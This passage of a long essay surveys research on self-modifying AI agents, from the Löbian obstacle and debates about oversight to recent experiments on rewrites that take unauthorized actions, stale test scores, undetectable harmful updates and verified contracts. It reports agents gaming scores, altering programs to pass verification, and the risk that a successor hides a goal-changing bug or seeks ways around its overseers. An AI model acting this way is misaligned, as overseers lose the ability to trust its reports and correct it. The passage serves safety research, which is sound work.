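A module that could also analyse code could approve more changes. Both sorting methods produce the same sorted list, so the module could prove that the new program makes the same plans, only faster, without predicting what happens to any cake. It would also have to check memory use, since merge sort usually needs space for a second copy of the list. It could even approve a new planner that makes quite different plans, provided the same module kept checking each one, as the old budget test did for the negotiating successor.

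Rewriting the module itself is the hard case, because the old module has to assess whether the new one will make sound assessments. If the old module requires a proof that the new one's conclusions are true, it may face the Löbian obstacle. Accepting a negligible probability of disaster instead, as in the thought experiment, may lead it to approve many rewrites whose small risks add up.

Keeping the module fixed avoids this but may limit how much the AI can gain. As the planner improves, it will produce plans whose effects the module can't predict. The module will veto those plans or, if it treats a wrong prediction as reliable, approve a dangerous one. This can happen even though the goddess removed the module's bugs, because correct code can still rely on a poor model of the world.

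### Judgement in place of proof

Fallenstein tried to find the source of the disagreement by imagining a complete emulation of Steinhardt's brain that edits itself to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes, judging each by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with different values, stop working, or realise that it couldn't be confident enough and leave most of the changes unmade. Fallenstein thought that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the Löbian obstacle but isn't reliable enough, and knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except formally verified proof. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that this was where they differed. He thought some way of reasoning that was more like human thought than formal logic would probably be safe enough.

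Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling-agents paper at MIRI's workshops, took a position between theirs. He disagreed with Steinhardt, arguing that the problem was interesting because nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". But in his blog essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, also on Arbital, he argued that the problem wasn't especially important for safety.

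Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. To decide whether to build an agent B, A has to estimate how good the world would be if B existed. A can do this as well as people can, so it won't predictably overrate or underrate B. People hire accountants without a proof that they reason soundly, and A doesn't need such a proof about B either.

He expects researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because an AI that couldn't reason about its successors wouldn't have reached human level. If they don't, they can delegate it to the AI, since a human-level AI would be as good as people at judging a design's reliability. He considers the worry that careful developers might need so much confidence in a design that they would fall behind reckless ones. Working out the theory early might save them time, but he guesses not much.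 A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* similarly concedes that people able to build a safe AI might resolve the Löbian obstacle as a side effect of other work.

The argument is persuasive about what follows from having an agent A with our values and good judgement, but it assumes that somebody can build A and can tell that they have succeeded. If the agent's values are slightly wrong, it will use its judgement to choose successors that serve the wrong values well. Christiano is therefore making a point about priorities, that stable self-improvement adds little difficulty once we have A.

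Judging successors well may also take more than ordinary human skill. Suppose A compares a hundred equally good designs, and its estimate of each is off by a random amount. If A picks the design with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the largest error in its favour, so the design will turn out worse than A expected. An agent that understands this effect can correct for it, but people often don't.

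Christiano also considers whether a gap in the first agent's reasoning could become permanent. If its designers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the agent might regard it as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. He doubts this, because an agent that wants to predict the world well will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. People similarly trust themselves because they have a record of being right, not because they have an axiom that their beliefs are true, and new evidence can overturn that trust. This explains how an agent could manage without a reflection principle. But a record of success is weaker evidence about a successor that works in a new way, or about a kind of mistake that an agent makes only once.

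### Tens of changes or billions

The more often an agent has to be right, the more reliable its judgement must be. If each of n changes independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

| Number of changes | Risk of each | Chance that none causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 37% |
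| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | practically none |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 90% |

Ten independent changes that each have a 1% risk of failure are safer overall than a million that each have a risk of 1 in a million. An agent that made billions of independent changes would need more confidence in each one than testing could hope to provide. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. One participant in the 2013 thread recommended Ben Goertzel's GOLEM design, in which an agent runs a proposed successor in simulation instead of proving things about it. Simulated trials are easier to run, but just as many are needed.

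Christiano thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply to 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, in line with his figure of more than 13. An AI that much better at designing AI would soon make its builders' earlier work obsolete, so he would speak of tens of changes at most. A million changes with the same total effect would each improve the system by only about 0.00026%.

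He also argues that an AI loses little by saving up small improvements and installing them together. If it waits until it has gathered a 30% gain, then just before the update it works at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had. That 23% loss is just inside his limit of 25%. The average loss is smaller. If research speeds up in proportion to the gains already installed, waiting slows it by about 13% overall.

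But grouping edits into packages doesn't remove their risks. If each of a million edits has an independent 1 in a million chance of being catastrophic, a package of 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing a catastrophic edit, and the chance that all ten packages are safe is 37%. Packages help if there is time to test each one as a whole, or if the edits' failures aren't independent.

Christiano's count also covers only the improvements that today's researchers might prepare for. The chain of successors could continue past ten improvements, and if every later change also carried a 1% risk, the chance of getting through a hundred would be 37%. His position therefore requires the risk to fall as the designers improve. A participant in another discussion pointed out that risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2% however long the series continues (the limit is about 1.1%). Someone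 else asked why independent risks should fall so quickly. Better designers might well be better at catching mistakes, but they would also be attempting harder changes.

Correlation between failures affects the total risk more than anything else. If one hidden flaw ruins either every change or none, the total risk equals the risk of a single change. For ten changes with a 1% risk each, that is 1%, compared with almost 10% if failures were independent. For a million changes with a risk of 1 in a million each, it is 1 in a million, compared with 63%. Real cases lie between these extremes. Christiano expects related changes to fail together, and points out that an ordinary software update combines many small features without being almost certain to fail.

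*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues for proof on the grounds that all the proved rewrites share one main risk, that the trusted base is wrong, so separate risks don't pile up with each rewrite. The disagreement is about whether other methods can also keep risks from piling up.

Steinhardt suggested using martingales, a tool from statistics, and Fallenstein worked out how they might apply. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how secure the agent is. If X reaches 0, there is a catastrophe and X stays at 0. Suppose the agent makes only changes that don't lower the expected value of X. Since X is never more than 1, the probability that it is above 0 is at least its expected value. The chance of never having a catastrophe is therefore at least the starting value of X, however many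 changes the agent makes.

For example, let X start at 0.95. If a change has a 1% risk of catastrophe, success must raise X to at least 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The agent can make five such changes, after which X is about 0.999. A sixth would require X to exceed 1, so any later change must have a risk of about 0.1% or less. The rule therefore limits the total risk from all changes to 5%.

Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the goal, because it doesn't specify what X measures or how to find changes that obey the rule. Steinhardt accepted that it might only be a rephrasing but thought it suggested a method in which the agent takes a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. As it stands, the proposal shows that a long chain could be safe without a proof at each step, but it doesn't give an agent a way to achieve this.

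### Predecessors that watch their successors

Christiano would rely mostly on oversight instead of proof. Earlier versions of a system can watch later ones and confirm that each change does what it should. When a change improves the system only slightly, the old version can still follow the new one's arguments and judge its finished work. Developers can also set up a new system so that deception is hard to hide. A system presumably has to calculate when to deceive, and an overseer might monitor that calculation.

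Christiano worries about bugs that the agent itself would hide. If a payment agent crashes after a rewrite, its owner can restore the old version. A dangerous rewrite changes the agent's goal but leaves its behavior almost exactly as intended, which gives the agent a reason to conceal the fault. He thinks developers can avoid this narrow class of bugs much more easily than bugs in general.

Participants in another online discussion compared examples of both kinds. One said that a bug had made OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota 2 lose reward for reaching level 25, but they still played well. If most bugs only make a system somewhat worse, it can notice that its performance has dropped and undo the change. Another participant worried about errors that cancel out. Suppose a system's goal has the wrong sign, so that it rewards failure, but a second mistake makes the system minimise its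 reward, so it behaves well. If it then repairs only one of the mistakes, it will pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted. The first participant replied that anyone would notice such a reversal at once. That is likely if the reversal affects everything the system does, but less likely if it affects only rare situations or if the system is capable enough to see that it should hide the reversal.

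Christiano also argues that bugs do the most harm in computer security, where an adversary searches for improbable weaknesses, and that AI design generally has no adversary. He considers a possible exception, an AI that searches for ways around its overseers because this serves its goals, but doesn't think it resembles a security adversary in the relevant ways. This may be true if the successor has the right goals, but the overseers are there in case it doesn't, and a capable successor with the wrong goals would have a strong reason to look for their weaknesses.

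How much several overseers help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three overseers each miss 1 dangerous rewrite in 100 and fail independently, all three will miss only 1 in a million. If they all miss the same rewrites, the group will still miss 1 in 100. Christiano considers it unlikely that one unforeseen situation would defeat several different supervisory systems at once. But his overseers include earlier versions of the system they are watching, which may share much of its code and many of its assumptions. Correlated failures would make such a group less useful, even though correlation makes a long series of changes safer.

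## How do checks fail when agents keep rewriting themselves?

Steinhardt and Fallenstein had no realistic self-improving agents to examine in 2013, but researchers have since built many that choose between rewrites by testing them. In several experiments, a program kept running even after a test detected that it was unsafe.

### Choosing rewrites by their test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own source code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

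1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tries the new agent on 10 programming tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and (on one of the two benchmarks) on another 140 if it is among the best.
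4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

This is deliberately looser than a validation gate. An agent with a low score still enters the archive and only becomes less likely to have offspring. A strict gate would have discarded two ancestors of the best agent because they scored lower than their own parents. HarnessX and Self-Harness are stricter. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, they look for tasks where a change has worsened performance before they adopt it.

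After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agent never changed. The gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a later system that did better on both benchmarks with less computing time.

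The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, compared with 30.7% on the full benchmark. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a more serious weakness in other self-evolving agents, where the tests used to select updates agreed with results on new episodes only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules led to fewer setbacks but didn't make the judgements more accurate.

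Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes, recorded every change and found no malicious behaviour. But they also report a separate experiment in which one agent earned a perfect score without fixing the fault the score was meant to measure.

### A permission rule that changed after testing

Coding benchmarks provide little evidence about safety. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) collects reports of safety getting worse as agents change their models, memories, tools or workflows. In one case, an agent's completion rate for unsafe computer tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Such before-and-after figures don't show which part of the checking failed.

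Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for this question in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. In each run, a fixed language model repeatedly rewrites a small program that receives requests and must carry out only the authorized ones. The tasks involve returning data to users with a valid session, writing files inside a permitted folder, using tools that need approval, and acting on a simulated user's consent.

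Each run begins with a correct program, called the founder. In every generation, the editor writes two new versions, usually with instructions to make the program use fewer resources without breaking any rule. The environment keeps its own record of what the program does, so the program can't hide an unauthorized action. A program that refuses every request counts as incorrect, so a payment step can't pass by refusing every bill.

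Checking permissions is expensive, so the editors looked for ways to do it less often. A typical shortcut uses a version number that changes whenever someone alters the permission:

```
founder:     if fullCheck(permission) then act

rewritten:   v := version(permission)
             if v ≠ savedVersion then
                 allowed := fullCheck(permission)
                 savedVersion := v
             if allowed then act
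```

In one experiment, a full check used 12 units, while reading the version number and acting used 1 each. For ten requests under an unchanged permission, the founder used 130 units and the rewritten program used 32. Both programs are correct as long as a permission can't lapse without a new version number.

Three editors (Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) each produced 24 series of programs, and for four generations the system adopted a program only if it passed the full test suite. The researchers then added a new dependency. In half the series, a permission now depended on another permission further up. For example, if the owner dismisses a bookkeeper who approves bills for the payment agent, her approvals become invalid but keep the same version numbers. In the other half, a permission depended on the resource's sensitivity, which could also change without a new version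 number.

Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had reached by then, 22 now took unauthorized actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All 72 founder programs stayed correct because they requested the full check every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a careful editor. In another experiment, where the rules stayed the same, its series ran a correct program in all 792 generations, while Qwen3 Coder's series often ran unsafe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcuts were valid under the old rules but depended on a fact that later stopped being true. The payment agent that checked bills against a morning copy of its budget failed for the same reason.

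### How old scores keep an unsafe program in use

The researchers supplied new rules and tests as soon as they introduced the dependency. Systems that used these to test the current program and its rewrites were safe again by the next generation. The failures persisted in systems that chose programs from an archive using scores recorded before the change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether existing software would do this by giving similar tasks to OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and to three functions copied unchanged from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Those functions pick parents, update the archive and compute scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each edited half of the 48 histories, and the new dependency appeared after the eighth edit.

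Selecting programs by their old scores left an unsafe program in use in 22 of the 48 histories, all edited by GPT-5.6 Sol. After 100 edits, the system still chose the same 22 programs, although each of those archives also held a correct one. In one archive, the unsafe program came from the third edit and had a stored score of about 0.108, but it would have scored 0 under the new tests. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the system never compared them with the old program on the same tests.

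The borrowed functions have no step for updating scores when the tests change. This wasn't an error in the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, because the benchmark stayed the same throughout a run.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues added such a step, which they call score refresh. It tests every archived program again, replaces the stored scores and feedback, and then lets the search continue. They split each of the 48 histories into two branches after 20 edits, refreshed the scores in one branch, and compared the programs in use after 60 edits:

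| Scores used for selection | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In the archive with the program from the third edit, the refresh switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written anything new.

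The independent tests used longer chains of permissions and mixed different requests together, and their results were never shown to the editors or used by the selection rule. One of the three remaining unsafe programs had a bug that no sequence in the original suite exposed. It saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Suppose it has approved bills A and B under version 1, and the owner then withdraws permission, which creates version 2. When bill A arrives again, the program detects the new number, makes a full check, refuses the bill and saves version 2. When bill B arrives again, the saved number matches the current one, so the program uses its old approval and pays the bill.

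Another comparison used the 72 series from the previous experiment and separated the program that runs from the program that the editor revises. Retesting only the program that the editor revises left all 22 unsafe programs running. When only the program that runs was retested, none of the 22 remained according to the original suite, but 2 series were still unsafe on the independent tests.

The problem seen with GPT-5.6 Sol and permission systems invented for the experiment also occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, on a task built around Casbin, a real engine for enforcing access rules. On that task, selection by old scores left unsafe programs running in 12 of 24 histories, while selection by current tests left none running.

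### What happens when every candidate fails

An unsafe program can also stay in use even when the rules never change and the tests are up to date. In each generation, the system checks the current program and the editor's two new versions, then runs the best of those that pass. If none pass, one simple rule is to reject the new versions and keep the current program, even though it also failed.

A faulty program could pass the gate because, in several of the experiments, the gate used only half of its 24 tests for the first three generations. One rewrite from the third generation cut running costs from 1,584 units to 396 by reusing a user's consent without checking that it was still current. It failed the full suite in every generation from the fourth to the twelfth, which was the last. It kept running because its proposed replacements also failed. On a separate set of 24 tests, it took 15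 unauthorized actions.

A follow-up with 198 series found 346 generations in which an unsafe program ran after the full suite had come into use. In all 346, the suite had rejected the current program and both alternatives, and the system kept running the current one. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of them. A better editor makes this rarer, but the system still needs a rule for what to run when every candidate fails. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors, every candidate failed in 14 of the 84 attempts to repair a faulty program. Each time, keeping the current program was unsafe and going back to the founder was safe.

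Validated rollback replaces the rule, so a faulty program no longer keeps running when its rewrites are rejected. When all the candidates fail, the system runs an earlier program that passes the current tests, if there is one. Otherwise, it pauses until the editor produces a program that passes.

A system that rolls back to an earlier program has to test it again. In the 72 series where permissions gained a new dependency, Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at the latest program that had passed the full suite before the change. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe, 15 had other errors, and only 37 were correct. Hardware changes also limit rollback. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that replacing a robot's gripper can invalidate behaviour that no software rollback can restore.

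Pausing protects the system when even the founder has become invalid. In 24 histories, the researchers introduced a receipt requirement that no existing program met. The editor produced a valid program in the first generation in 23 of them and in the second generation in the other. In that history, a system that kept its current program ran an unsafe one for a generation, while a system that could pause took no action.

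Across 288 series of continual edits for efficiency, editing without validated rollback cut running costs by 60.9% on average, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. With validated rollback, all 288 were correct, and running costs still fell by 43.5%. These figures exclude testing, which costs more than the rewrites save if each program handles only one batch of work before the next rewrite. At 100 batches per program, the total cost including tests is about 65% of what the original program would have cost.

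Which program the editor revises also affects how quickly a system recovers. Starting from 42 faulty programs, three editors still had 14 unsafe ones after six generations when they kept revising the current program, but only 1 when they revised the founder instead. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger editors recovered well either way.

All of these experiments use small programs, a correct founder, written rules and tests that judge the tested cases correctly. A "certificate" in the paper is a recorded pass on a test suite, not a proof. An experiment with more realistic airline and retail conversations gave no sign that repeated editing made agents less safe. After a user withdrew permission, agents proposed unauthorized actions in 16 of 168 cases before being edited for efficiency and in 14 of 168 afterward. The testbed therefore shows how a known failure can persist,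 but not how often this happens in agents that people use.

### Updates that a verifier can't tell apart

In those experiments, the tests had at least been able to detect most of the unsafe programs. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, study harmful updates that a system's built-in verifier can't detect at all. They call two updates verifier-equivalent if the verifier receives exactly the same information about both. Let r(u) be everything the verifier sees about an update u, and let g be its rule for deciding. Then:

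```
If  r(u) = r(v),  then  g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).
```

A stricter threshold changes g, but g still accepts both updates or rejects both. If one update is safe and the other harmful, the check can distinguish them only with more information.

One example is a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates to the agent's program each earned a reward of 50 in 5 steps. The verifier received only the reward and the number of steps. A hidden safety measure gave two of the updates 50 points and the other two 0.

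DoppelVet adds a comparison before the agent adopts an update:

- It searches for an alternative that gives the verifier exactly the same information but behaves as differently as possible.
- It runs the proposed update and the alternative from the same starting state.
- It shows both runs to a language model, which judges whether the proposed update is riskier. The model does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and DoppelVet averages the two scores.
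- It adopts the proposed update, rejects it or abstains. It also abstains if it can't find a suitable alternative.

The benchmark has two parts. The first uses six small grid worlds in which the researchers could run every possible update. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden safety measure. In four of the worlds, some verifier-equivalent updates differed in safety. The test set contains 446 updates, 186 of them harmful. The second part uses notes that customer-service agents for a shop and an airline keep in memory, with fixed rules for identifying forbidden actions. It contains 265 comparisons, 40 of which include a harmful candidate.

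Duan and colleagues tested whether small errors build up by following 464 starting programs from the grid worlds through ten generations of updates, with monitoring and rollback switched off. They counted a trajectory as degraded if any adopted update lowered the hidden measure below its starting value.

| How the system chose updates | Trajectories with a harmful update | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
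|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in verifier | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Language model judging each run alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

The drop from 30.39% to 0.43% means 2 trajectories instead of 141. About two-thirds of the drop came from showing the run to a language model at all, and the rest came from the comparison. Strong models gain little from comparison in the grid worlds. Detection is scored as the chance that a method rates a random harmful update as riskier than a random safe one. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% there when it judged each run alone, and 99.6% with DoppelVet. On the customer-service conversations, the same model improved from 89.5% to 93.7%.

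The benefit was also smaller when the customer-service agents used the notes in new conversations. Notes chosen by the built-in verifier led to violations in 40 of 176 conversations, and notes chosen by DoppelVet led to violations in 34. Searching for an alternative is easy in a tiny world with a complete list of updates, but much harder when the updates are sentences. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison also can't certify that an update is safe, because both options may be harmful.

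### Safeguards that tests don't miss

A check can also approve removing a safeguard because another one still prevents the harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave agents four overlapping written safeguards and ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In most loops, each generation proposed deleting one safeguard. If two safeguards were each enough to prevent a harm, deleting one barely changed the agent's behaviour, so the tests gave little reason to reject the deletion, even though it left the agent one deletion away from being unsafe.

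Using more tests sometimes made agents more likely to lose their safeguards. Safeguards can reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks, so deleting one may really improve its score, and a larger set of tests can detect a smaller improvement. At one level of this reduction, a gate that required statistically significant gains kept all six agents protected when it used 20 tasks, but none when it used 40. More trials give better evidence about what they measure, but these mainly measured task success.

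The edits had removed some protection, which mattered when So and colleagues reused the instructions with a weaker model. Harm that had been rare with the original model became common because the weaker model didn't reliably follow the remaining safeguards. The developers could preserve the overlap between safeguards by forbidding edits to the safety text or by testing what happens when each safeguard is missing.

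### Which failures would a proof have prevented?

A proof about a self-modifying agent can stop applying because the program changes, an assumption becomes false, or a rewrite alters the checker or the specification. Only some of the failures in these experiments happened this way. In others, the check had a gap from the start, or it worked and the system ignored the result.

| Failure | What went wrong with the check | Would a proof have prevented it? |
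|---|---|---|
| A new dependency makes saved permissions invalid | An assumption stopped being true | No, a proof under the old rules would also be out of date |
| Old scores keep an unsafe program in use | The system reused a result from the old rules | No, unless it also rechecked its proofs |
| Mixed requests lead to an unauthorized payment | The tests left out some sequences | Yes |
| A rejected program keeps running | The system ignored the result | Only while the rules stay the same |
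| Two updates look the same but differ in safety | The verifier had no information about the harm | Only if the specification covers the harm |
| A score rises but the fault remains | The score did not capture the fault | Only if the specification describes the fault itself |
| Overlapping safeguards disappear | The tests measured behaviour, not spare protection | Only if the specification requires the overlap |

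The program that confused bills A and B is the clearest case for proof. Proving it correct would require an invariant such as "if the saved version number is current, every saved decision is current". Saving version 2 after checking only bill A breaks this invariant, so the proof would fail at that line, even if nobody had thought of the sequence of requests that exposes the bug.

With the new permission dependency, a proof would have failed along with the tests, but it would have left a more useful record. A proof of the rewritten program has to include the assumption that permissions never lapse without a new version number, so someone adding the dependency could search for proofs that rely on that assumption and withdraw them. A passing test result doesn't come with a list of the assumptions behind it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends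 recording what each assessment depends on, so that later edits trigger new checks of the affected assumptions.

Requiring proofs from the start would have kept out the programs that passed only half of the tests. But after the rules change, the current program might have no valid proof, and a system that keeps it by default would still run it. Preventing this requires verifying the code that decides what to run. The specification could be that this code never runs a program without a valid check under the current rules. This is a fixed property of a small piece of ordinary code, so verifying it doesn't require trusting the editor's reasoning.

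In the sushi example, all four updates provably reach the goal in 5 steps, but a proof of that wouldn't show what happens to the sushi. Unlike a proof checker, DoppelVet can sometimes detect a harm that nobody wrote down, because a language model comparing two runs side by side may recognize that one is worse.

These experiments provide little evidence about agents that rewrite their own checkers, because the researchers didn't let the agents change the main checks. Some newer systems allow more changes. Hyperagents, for example, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). If an agent can also change its evaluator, a higher score may mean only that the tests have become easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests running the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference on the same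 unchanged programs, to see which decisions differ and whether independent results support the change.

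## What can be guaranteed about self-modifying AI agents now?

Systems from 2025 and 2026 offer four kinds of guarantee about an agent that keeps changing. The first is that each output satisfies a written contract. The second is that nothing counts as a success until a fixed checker confirms it. The third is that rewrites are unlikely to lower an average score, and the fourth is that the agent's authority doesn't grow when it copies or restores itself. Each guarantee depends on code or records that the agent can't rewrite.

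### A contract on every output

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, describe a system in which one language model, the planner, writes an agent program that calls other models. Training may later change those models' parameters. The user states a contract in first-order logic, which can make claims about all inputs at once:

```
for every input x:   if Φ(x), then Ψ(x, f(x))
```

Here f is the agent program, Φ defines which inputs are valid, and Ψ defines what must be true of the output. Φ and Ψ are Hoare's precondition and postcondition, applied to a whole agent.

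One of the test problems is to find a formula that fits noisy measurements. The user knows that the true curve never falls below certain bounds, so for x ≥ 0 the contract requires f(x) ≥ x^0.8 when x is at most 1, and f(x) ≥ √x when x is at least 1. The program may use neural networks to choose numbers in the formula, but it can't call them directly. The planner has to wrap each call in a guard that has a smaller contract of its own:

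```
guardedCall(x):
    feedback := none
    repeat up to 5 times:
        y := model(prompt(x, feedback))
        if contract(x, y) then return y
        feedback := the parts of the contract that y broke
    return fallback(x, y)
```

This is a rejection sampler, which draws answers from a model and discards those that fail a check. The fallback is ordinary code with no learned parameters. In the curve problem, the smaller contract requires the network's number to lie between two limits, and the fallback moves the network's last answer to the nearest permitted number. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, proves that the fallback satisfies the smaller contract.

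The guard always returns either an answer that has just passed the check or one from the fallback. Neither case depends on the network's parameters, so the smaller contract holds for all parameter values. This works only if a program can evaluate the contract on a single answer, so the smaller contracts can't contain phrases like "for every number".

Dafny then tries to prove the user's contract from the contracts of the guarded calls. One candidate program was a straight line, a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. It failed, as it should, because a and b might both be 0. Another candidate passed:

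```
if x ≤ 0 then return 0
a := guarded number between 1.0 and 1.5
d := guarded number between 0.5 and 0.8
return a · x^d
```

When x is at most 1, raising it to a power of at most 0.8 gives at least x^0.8. When x is at least 1, raising it to a power of at least 0.5 gives at least √x. Multiplying by a number that is at least 1 preserves both bounds. Training starts only after this proof, and no values it finds can break the contract. Here it found 1.11·x^0.503, very close to the true curve, √(1.23x). The payment agent could use the same method to guard a network that proposes payments, with the contract amount ≤ budget − spent and a fallback that pays nothing.

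The models' parameters can therefore change without a new proof, and the agent program can change if Dafny verifies the new version. The user's contract, the verifier and a library of trusted functions stay fixed. The trusted base also includes the axioms that describe those functions and the tool that translates verified Dafny code into the Python that runs.

In two of the other tasks, the agent adds annotations to a program to help Dafny verify it, and the contract forbids any other change. Without such a rule, agents sometimes passed verification by altering the program. In the customer-service tasks, every action must comply with company policy, given the actions before it. In the mathematics task, the agent turns word problems into formulas, which must follow a fixed grammar.

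| Task | Success with contracts | Best comparison method | Violations by that method | Answers from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0% | 86.9% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | 89.1% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Retail customer service | 53.6% | 42.2% | 0% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | 52.6% | 39.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Word problems to formulas | 66.0% | 44.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

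SEVerA had no violations on any task. For the curve problems, it found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. An earlier method that also uses a language model broke the bounds in about a third of the cases.

The main drawback was slower annotation, at 18.2 seconds per HumanEvalDafny program compared with 9.8 for the language model alone. Banerjee and colleagues argue that contracts raise success rates because they rule out shortcuts during the search. Some of the gain may simply come from letting the model try again with feedback from the guard on its errors, since success on HumanEvalDafny fell to 88.8% without that feedback. Some of the test sets are also small. The published splits leave 38 airline conversations, so the lead there amounts to five conversations.

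Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, some program that obeys the contract scores at least as well as an unguarded model. One condition is that every permitted output scores higher than every forbidden one. This excludes the case in which breaking the rule would raise the score, and the owner would lose something by enforcing the contract.

The proof covers retraining in every task, but the experiments included retraining only for the word problems and the curves. A contract guarantees only what it states. For example, the customer-service agents never broke policy but failed to resolve nearly half of the requests.

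### A checker outside the code that the agent rewrites

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, give the agent more freedom, because nobody has to prove anything about its new code. The agent proves theorems in Lean and may rewrite its prompts, its tools, its proof search method and the procedure by which it modifies itself. A fixed runtime decides what counts as a proof. The guarantee is that every theorem the system records as solved has a proof that Lean accepts.

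As in proof-carrying code, an untrusted party does the searching and a fixed checker does the checking, but these proofs are about mathematics and say nothing about the agent's own program. Since the agent writes code that runs close to the scoring, the runtime takes several precautions:

- It ignores the agent's own report of success, puts the returned proof together with the original theorem and checks them again.
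- It rejects proofs with commands that could replace the theorem with a different one.
- It rejects "sorry" and "admit", which Lean accepts as placeholders for missing proofs.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the files, and it undoes or rejects any change to the protected ones.

Li and colleagues describe the result as hard to spoof, which is a weaker claim than a proof that the agent can't reach the checker. Several agents also came to rely on a Lean command called native_decide, which settles a statement by compiling it and running the result. Accepting such a proof requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel.

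The first agent made a single attempt at each theorem. Over 15 generations, each with up to three new agents, the system favoured agents that solved more of 76 practice tasks. The tasks stayed the same in one run and became harder in a second. In that second run, whenever the best agent solved more than 30% of the tasks, the system could replace up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. The replacements came from the next level of difficulty if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the current level.

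The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 problems kept aside for testing. The best agent from the run with fixed tasks solved 32.0%, and the best from the run with harder tasks solved 45.1%. Harder practice may well have helped, but Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind. They also tested eight later agents from the run with harder tasks and only two from the run with fixed tasks, which gave the harder run more chances of a high score.

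The guarantee doesn't ensure that agents improve. The agent tested from generation 2 solved 38.9% of the problems, while the one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, fewer than the original. The system still didn't credit that agent with any theorem it had failed to prove. The fixed part also limits what agents can invent. One agent crashed on nearly every task because its searchable index of known results worked by starting another program, which the runtime forbids. Goedel-Architect, a workflow designed by people, solves 99.2% of the same test problems, but it uses a different language model, so the gap doesn't measure how much keeping the checker fixed reduces performance.

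### Accepting rewrites on statistical evidence

Most tasks people want agents to do have no checker that can confirm success the way Lean checks proofs. Designers can still limit the probability that an agent adopts a rewrite of itself that makes it worse on average.

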